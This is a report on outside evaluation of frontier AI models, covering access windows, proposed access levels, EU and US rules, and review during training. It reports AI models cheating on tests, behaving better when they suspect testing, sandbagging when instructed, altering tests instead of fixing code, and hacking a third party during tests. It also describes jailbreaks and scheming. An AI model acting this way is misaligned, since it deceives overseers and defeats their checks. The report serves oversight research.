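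| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time with the model | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release; the evaluation took three | 15–20 |
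| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before release | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | 6 |

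GPT-5 is the only model in the table that could have met the European benchmark. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model exactly 20 weekdays later, on August 7. But METR delivered preliminary results on August 1, and it is unclear whether its access continued until the release.

The figures may overstate the time for testing, because an evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch also has to set up the tests and write up the results before the system card goes out. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The table leaves out evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, which could have been longer or shorter.

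Longer access is possible. OpenAI let outside testers try snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch in May. The testers saw the model at several stages of training, although the system card doesn't specify how long each of them had access.

Comparable figures for the models of the second half of 2026 are hard to find. METR's list of evaluations includes GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September but gives only dates. It ends there, so it doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers complained that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table can't show whether they are right about the trend, because it mixes different evaluators and kinds of test.

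### What Apollo could not do in the time

Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second one two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

Apollo later listed Opus 4.6 among the models that had speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. This is probably why Apollo's existing tests were not enough. If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, the evaluator learns little about how it would behave with real users and needs new experiments to find out.

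If Apollo had run its standard tests and reported the results, readers of the system card would have had no easy way to tell how little the scores meant. By declining, Apollo avoided giving false comfort, but this didn't delay the release.

On March 12, five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its reviews of two versions of the company's report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version, and METR's reviewers could judge whether the company's reasoning held up, but by then customers were already using the model.

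Apollo's problem is common, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs to attempt a task, or rerun tests that failed. Evaluators can still run the tests they already have, but these tend to reveal only obvious weaknesses. They may miss a dangerous ability because nobody worked out how to draw it out of the model, or overestimate one because they had no time to check a surprising result.

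Suppose an evaluator needs 20 working days: four to get the model running with its tools, eight to build a test for a new ability, four to run it and four to analyse the results. With ten days, the evaluator runs out of time before the new test is built. With five, the evaluator can spend one day running old tests after setup, but has no time to analyse the results.

Longer windows require company staff to spend more time supervising evaluators, and they may delay the release. The findings are also more likely to go out of date, because the developer may keep changing the model. An evaluator could partly avoid this by building its tests on an early checkpoint and running them on the final one. The developer would have to supply the early checkpoint long enough before the final one for the evaluator to build the tests.

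### What else gets in the way

Axios reported that evaluators often share one connection to the model, with a limit on how much they can use it. The limit matters most when they test for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the limit allows 300 runs a day, that test takes ten days.

An evaluator who can't read the developer's hidden instructions to a model may not know whether the model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the instructions tell it to refuse. Developers could share those instructions, along with what the training data contained, how they ran their own tests and what they found. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful, but METR could not check it.

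Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Evaluators who can read it can sometimes see that a model underperformed on purpose or planned to mislead the user, but developers don't always share it. OpenAI gave several organisations access to the chain of thought for GPT-5, and it gave METR the raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol.

**Late changes.** AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore has an independent finding about the earlier safeguards, but must rely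 mainly on OpenAI's account of the ones it released.

Many models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market used by hackers and governments.

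METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. Tests that are harder to cheat on would help, but they take time to build.

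### Models that recognise a test

Extra days alone will not solve the problem of a model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate at which it secretly broke rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers couldn't run this experiment.

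Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough either, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. It measured the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. The activations suggested that the model was aware of a test in 6.5% of cases, but it mentioned this in only 0.8%.

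This makes a drop in such remarks hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Forkast reported that Apollo found awareness of testing in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. It hasn't been shown to do this unprompted in ordinary tests, but an outsider with a week of chat access would have little chance of noticing if it did.

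Apollo therefore asks for access as well as time. At a minimum, it wants outside evaluators to be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, train the model further, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has used a technique to stop its model from suspecting it is being tested, Apollo wants them to have the same technique. It also thinks they should generally get whatever access the company's own testers had. Apollo would benefit commercially from such a rule, but the o3 experiment is a good argument for it.

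### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access by combining what an evaluator can do with the model, what information they receive and how much time they have. To describe what an evaluator can do with the model, they use the division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access from a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells the evaluator | Time | Suitable for |
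|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to several versions, including ones without safety training; read the reasoning; switch filters off | Basic facts about the training data, the model's instructions and the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Also train it further, change how it picks words and see the probability of each word | Also the methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Models with a large jump in ability |
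| AL3 | Also examine and alter its internal workings | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1, the lowest level, requires 20 business days, so nearly every window in the earlier table is too short to meet it. Some evaluators in that table had AL1's other features, and a few had more. Apollo's minimum falls between AL2 and AL3.

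The parts of each level depend on one another. An evaluator with three days can't make use of a hundred pages of internal test reports. But deeper access can partly make up for limited time. To test whether a model will give one particular short answer, an evaluator who can see word probabilities can read a one-in-1,000 chance from a single response, instead of looking for the answer in 3,000 runs. This works less well for a long task that can go wrong in many ways.

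Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a model with private weights, so the case for AL3 rests on research with models that anyone can download. They relied on public reports, and companies may privately give more access than those reports show.

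### What Europe asks for

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies can voluntarily use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* covers the most capable models.

An appendix to the chapter calls a benchmark of "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. The word "most" lets a company argue that a particular test needs less. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, similarly says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems.

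Another appendix requires companies that sign the code to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. A company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it was unable to appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators. If METR and Apollo are busy with one company's release, another company may have a plausible reason to go without an outside evaluation.

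Some in the industry objected to the drafters' demands for time, computing power and unrestricted access. They argued that these went far beyond existing practice and that the code should accept several ways of using outside assessment. The access windows above support the claim about existing practice, but a code that only described that practice would have set the benchmark at about a week.

### What the United States asks for

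President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the order:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
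3. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or permit. The White House had postponed an earlier signing over concerns about American competitiveness, and it cut the review window from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

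The American government can expect at most 30 days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the European minimum. The American window also ends earlier, at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. The scheme gives access only to the government, for tests of hacking ability, so METR and Apollo get no extra time from it.

An official told reporters that the administration had finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined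 to hand over key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them and reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

In June, OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models for government review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

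Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. But the secrecy also covers how the scheme works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation suggests adding government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, though adding them would use up some of a 30-day window.

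### Testing by permission

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations since GPT-4 and that they guard against blind spots in its own work. For GPT-5, it gave evaluators early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own test results. Where necessary, it also agreed not to keep the evaluators' data, which protects secret test questions.

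OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating its tests. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outside groups would have the resources to do the same. Over several weeks, OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside assessors, changed some of its procedures on their advice, and published its reasons for rejecting their other suggestions.

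OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models and the computing power to run them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access allowed a "more meaningful evaluation" of GPT-5 than of earlier models and that OpenAI deserved credit for providing it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

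The contracts also require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and assessors sign confidentiality agreements that cover anything an unreleased model produces. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. That report contained the embarrassing finding about cheating, so OpenAI doesn't veto everything unflattering. Readers still can't know what an assessor left out, or decided not to write because it would need approval.

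Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies provide access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator who publicly complains about getting only three days may get no access next time. Companies also have a competitive reason to keep the windows short, since one that gives evaluators four weeks may fall behind a rival that gives them one.

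Evaluators have little bargaining power. Apollo could refuse to assess Opus 4.6, but it couldn't make Anthropic wait. Britain's nuclear regulator can also run out of time, but then the vendor doesn't get approval. Some evaluators would rather start during training than push for a longer window before release.

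## What would outside review during AI training and internal use add?

Even a four-week access window opens only after a company has trained its model, when its own staff may already be using it. Evaluators who started during training could look for harm that happens before release and collect evidence that later training could erase. Outside evaluators have tried parts of this, mostly at Anthropic, but usually after the model was already in use and always on terms the company had accepted.

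### Harm before release

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their customers. A carmaker can crash-test a new car before selling any, because an unsold car endangers few people. A powerful AI model can do harm before its release, when a release test would come too late to prevent it. Thieves may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or the model itself may pursue unintended goals while working on the company's systems or even during training.

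Training is also hard to undo, because once a model's weights exist, somebody can steal them even if the company cuts off customers and stops its staff from using the model. METR therefore wanted companies to secure their weights before building more capable models, to forecast what those models would be able to do, and to test for dangerous abilities at least before using the models widely inside the company. It still thought tests before release were necessary.

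Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, went further in July 2026, writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's safety tests.

The breach supports Hobbhahn's point about timing, but it also shows that tests can be dangerous, and outsiders who test earlier will run more tests. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations for similar behaviour found no evidence that any AI agent had hacked a third party. Early checkpoints may be safer to test than the finished model because they are less capable, but this helps only if bad tendencies appear before dangerous abilities do.

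Developers can slow down during training when they have a reason to. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported doing so to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

### What an assessor would look for during training

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then makes it useful through post-training, which includes showing it good answers and using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another AI model) scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well.

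Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine this stage in what it calls a training-run assessment. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. To pass every test of the finished model, a scheming model would have to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice, and its reasoning would have to be too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other situations.

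Further training could produce both conditions. Suppose a model discovers that it scores better when it pretends to share its developers' goals. Because the idea is new, the model will probably spell it out in its written reasoning at first. But developers often reward shorter reasoning, and after thousands of repetitions the model may pretend without writing anything down. Training it to give polite answers can also make its reasoning sound more innocent. Whenever the developers catch it misbehaving, the model learns a little more about what they can see.

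This is a hypothesis. Nobody has yet seen a model start scheming in a real training run, and the Apollo researcher who wrote the proposal thinks only that scheming would more likely than not be much easier to detect during training than afterwards. If scheming arose in the earlier text-prediction stage, assessors might never be able to see it. Better methods of reading a model's internal workings could also make assessment during training unnecessary.

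The case for outside review during training is stronger for behaviour that somebody plants deliberately. A developer might train a model to do badly on certain tests unless a user types a secret phrase. Testers with only the finished model would have to guess the phrase, but it must appear somewhere in the training data.

Apollo describes three kinds of assessment, which need increasingly different skills.

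| What the assessor examines | What it could reveal | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Whether a bad tendency appeared, and when | Access to several saved versions and their raw reasoning, or the results of running the assessor's tests on them |
| Training data | Whether the model misbehaved on tasks it was really rewarded for, and what taught it to | Example answers, tasks, graders and transcripts of the model's attempts |
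| Decisions | How often the developer trained away a warning sign | A log of what staff noticed and what they changed in response |

The log matters because fixes that are each sensible can together produce a bad result. Suppose staff see alarming remarks in a model's reasoning and add training examples with nicer reasoning. If they do this ten times, they have in effect selected a model whose reasoning looks nice, however it behaves. Nobody could detect this selection from the finished model or from any single set of training data.

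### Keeping the evidence

Much of this evidence survives only if the developer decides to keep it. Training continually overwrites the weights, so an unsaved version is lost unless the developer repeats the run. Transcripts of millions of attempts take up space, so an engineer may delete them once the scores are in. The reason for adding a set of examples may be recorded only in a chat between two colleagues.

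A few saved checkpoints may not be enough to catch a warning sign that appears only briefly. Suppose the sign is visible for 10% of the training run, and an assessor tests evenly spaced checkpoints without knowing when it will appear. With four checkpoints, the chance that at least one falls in that period is about 40%. With ten it is close to 100%, though a test at the right checkpoint could still miss the sign. Testing every checkpoint is expensive, but if the developer has saved 50, an assessor who sees something odd in one can test the ones saved just before and after it.

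### Reporting a conclusion without the secrets

A developer may believe that no version of its model ever gamed its training, but it can't prove this in public without publishing its data and methods. Its word alone is weak evidence because it has an interest in the answer. An outsider can examine the private material and publish only the conclusion. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave this reason for admitting evaluators and added that some of the private material could help malicious actors.

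A developer can make it harder for competitors to copy its model by having assessors work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves, because copying a model from its transcripts takes a great many of them. These limits are less effective at protecting a new training technique, which may fit in one sentence that an assessor can remember. Developers usually protect that kind of secret with confidentiality agreements.

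Apollo suggests starting with less sensitive material. The assessor might receive only the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or the records of an old run that competitors no longer care about. Alternatively, the assessor could write instructions for an AI model to search the data for signs of scheming, and the developer could run the model and return the scores. The assessor would probably still need to see some raw examples to improve the instructions.

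### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have at least a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements.

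*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed independent check of that argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

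They disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of whether a saboteur would be caught. But they show that one change by someone with the right access can do enormous damage before anyone reacts.

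The reviewers also judged the test results weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use, because the tests covered a narrow set of tasks and DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. They argued that tests of the product alone could not justify a decision this serious, and that DeepMind should also have given evidence about its development process. Aviation regulators reached a similar conclusion about software long ago.

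The reviewers lacked basic information. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it as research. The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They didn't know whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. They also didn't know which staff would use the model or who would oversee that use.

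Some of the answers may have existed inside DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues noted that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis before continuing. Instead, they spent part of their time working out the risks themselves. They did not resolve how review could fit commercial deadlines or whether reviewers should join earlier in development.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

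METR has had much more contact with the company it reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using. METR read the unredacted report and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that no earlier checkpoint had deliberately done badly on tests.

METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, pressure that could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that its first answer might be wrong, and revised parts of its report.

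That correction is the best evidence so far that outsiders should ask about training. Anthropic had the records but had drawn too confident a conclusion from them. The question came too late to change how the company trained Opus 4, although METR noted that Anthropic had suggested steps to avoid such pressure in future models.

The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, began six days after the model's release. METR asked more than two dozen questions, some about training. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. After Anthropic described the results and a basic human check of the unscanned tasks, METR lowered its concern from significant to minor. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the tasks rather than the tasks themselves, so this fell short of the data inspection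 that Apollo has in mind.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had that evidence.

METR relied on public use even more in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so that answer might have meant 1% or 49%. Five people first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR thought the survey inadequate and accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and months of public use.

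### Looking at companies instead of models

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would withstand a determined effort to stop them. It also found that monitoring was useful but uneven.

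METR chose the assessment date independently of any product launch and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) called regular assessment of a whole company much more promising, for this kind of risk, than judging one model at release. The advantage is that the evaluator sees models the public doesn't know about. A periodic review can still miss a model that a company trains and starts using between two assessments.

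The companies could not veto the public report, but METR let any of them leave without the public knowing and withhold private facts. METR disclosed redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly to preserve working relationships.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators continuing access to assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes", as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company hardware and have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

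METR soon published two reports based on high access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If METR was right, the outside warning came almost four months late.

The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

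In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public and private versions were both accurate, but only someone with the private version would have known how close the figure was to 2.

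The terms of the reviews differed widely.

| Review | When it took place | What the reviewers saw | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | After DeepMind published its safety case | Public documents and one clarification | The reviewers, though DeepMind could comment |
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | After release | The unredacted report, written answers and an employee interview | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
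| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | From six days after release | The unredacted report and private answers | Anthropic could veto or redact; METR reworded one minor point |
| METR on four companies | A fixed month, whatever the companies were releasing | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information | METR, though companies could withhold private facts or leave silently |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | October 2026 | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact private facts, and METR could say so |

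Reviewers with more access haven't always had more freedom to publish. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had the least access, but they could publish everything they found.

### A review plan for one model

No frontier model has yet had outside review from before training until after release. The plan below combines METR's and Apollo's proposals with the staged reviews used for reactors and aircraft software.

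| Stage | Question | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Could the model outgrow the company's safeguards? | A forecast of its abilities, the security of the weights, and a list of the records staff will keep | Whether to start, and which results would pause the run |
| At checkpoints | Is the model gaming its training or gaining a dangerous ability? | Saved checkpoints, samples of training data and the log of fixes | Continue, investigate, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
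| Before internal deployment | What could it do with the access staff plan to give it, and would anyone notice? | Tests without safeguards, the list of permissions, and trials of the monitoring | Who may use it, and for what |
| Before release | Do the earlier conclusions hold for the exact version on sale? | New secret tests, a list of changes since the last review, and the safety case | Release, restrict or delay |
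| After release | Does real use contradict the safety case? | Incident reports, new ways around the safeguards, and changes to the model or its tools | Continue, restrict or withdraw |

Suppose a company is training a model to write software. Before the run starts, it predicts how well the model will do on a set of long programming tasks, and agrees with an outside evaluator to pause training if the model does much better than predicted. It also agrees to save 50 checkpoints and to log every change it makes in response to bad behaviour.

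At the twelfth checkpoint, the evaluator finds the model writing that it will alter a test instead of fixing the program. The company adds examples of honest reasoning, and the model stops writing such remarks. Because the evaluator has the log, it checks whether the model has also stopped altering tests, and finds that it still alters them without mentioning it. The company traces the problem to a grader that never checked whether the tests had changed, repairs the grader, and resumes training from the eleventh checkpoint. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might have found nothing wrong in its reasoning and a few suspicious test results.

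When the training run ends, engineers want the model to work on the company's own code. The evaluator recommends that the model start without access to the monitoring software, and the company agrees. This decision is separate from the decision to release the model, because the model may start work inside the company months before customers can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already describes a review that Anthropic itself carries out before internal deployment.

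The final review can then be shorter. In the earlier example of a 20-day evaluation, an evaluator who had done the preparation during training would need only eight days with the finished model. Apollo makes the same argument to developers, who worry that outside review will delay a launch.

The final judgement should still rest on secret tests, run by people who did not advise on the earlier fixes. METR recommended reserving a set of alignment tests that Anthropic's staff would never use to guide their work.

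### Would it work in practice?

Early findings go out of date, so assessment during training is worthwhile mainly for things that are easier to check then than afterwards, such as whether the model has hidden loyalties or a habit of deceiving graders. A well-equipped evaluator can learn most of what it needs to know about an ability such as writing malicious code from the finished model, although finding it earlier gives the company longer to prepare.

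The evidence may also be too ambiguous to support a verdict. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to speak of "verifying" and "auditing", and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. For example, when METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Readers who can't see that evidence can't form a different view. Publishing the method and the strongest evidence against the conclusion would help, even if the numbers stayed private.

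Developers have good reasons for secrecy, so it will remain an obstacle to outside review. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An organisation that held training records from several rival developers would be a more tempting target. Keeping the records on each developer's computers would reduce that risk.

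There are also too few evaluators. The review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. If five companies each released three major models a year, one review of that size per model would take 60 person-months, or five people working full time. If each of the five stages in the plan needed as much, the total would be 25 people. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably afford to hire. Finding experienced people is harder, because evaluators can learn to assess training runs only by seeing some, and developers hesitate to show theirs to people without experience. A pilot review of an old run would be an easy way for evaluators to start gaining that experience.

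Most people with the relevant experience know the developers well. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks ties like these would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. A wider choice of evaluators would help, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

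Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors. Anthropic says it has joined other companies in a White House accord, pledging to work with independent evaluators. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

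Without a legal duty, the plan's "decision" column describes what a company may choose to do. If an evaluator finds a problem at the twelfth checkpoint and recommends a pause, the company can keep training. A company could have left METR's four-company exercise without losing anything it needed to operate, and the public would not have known it had taken part.
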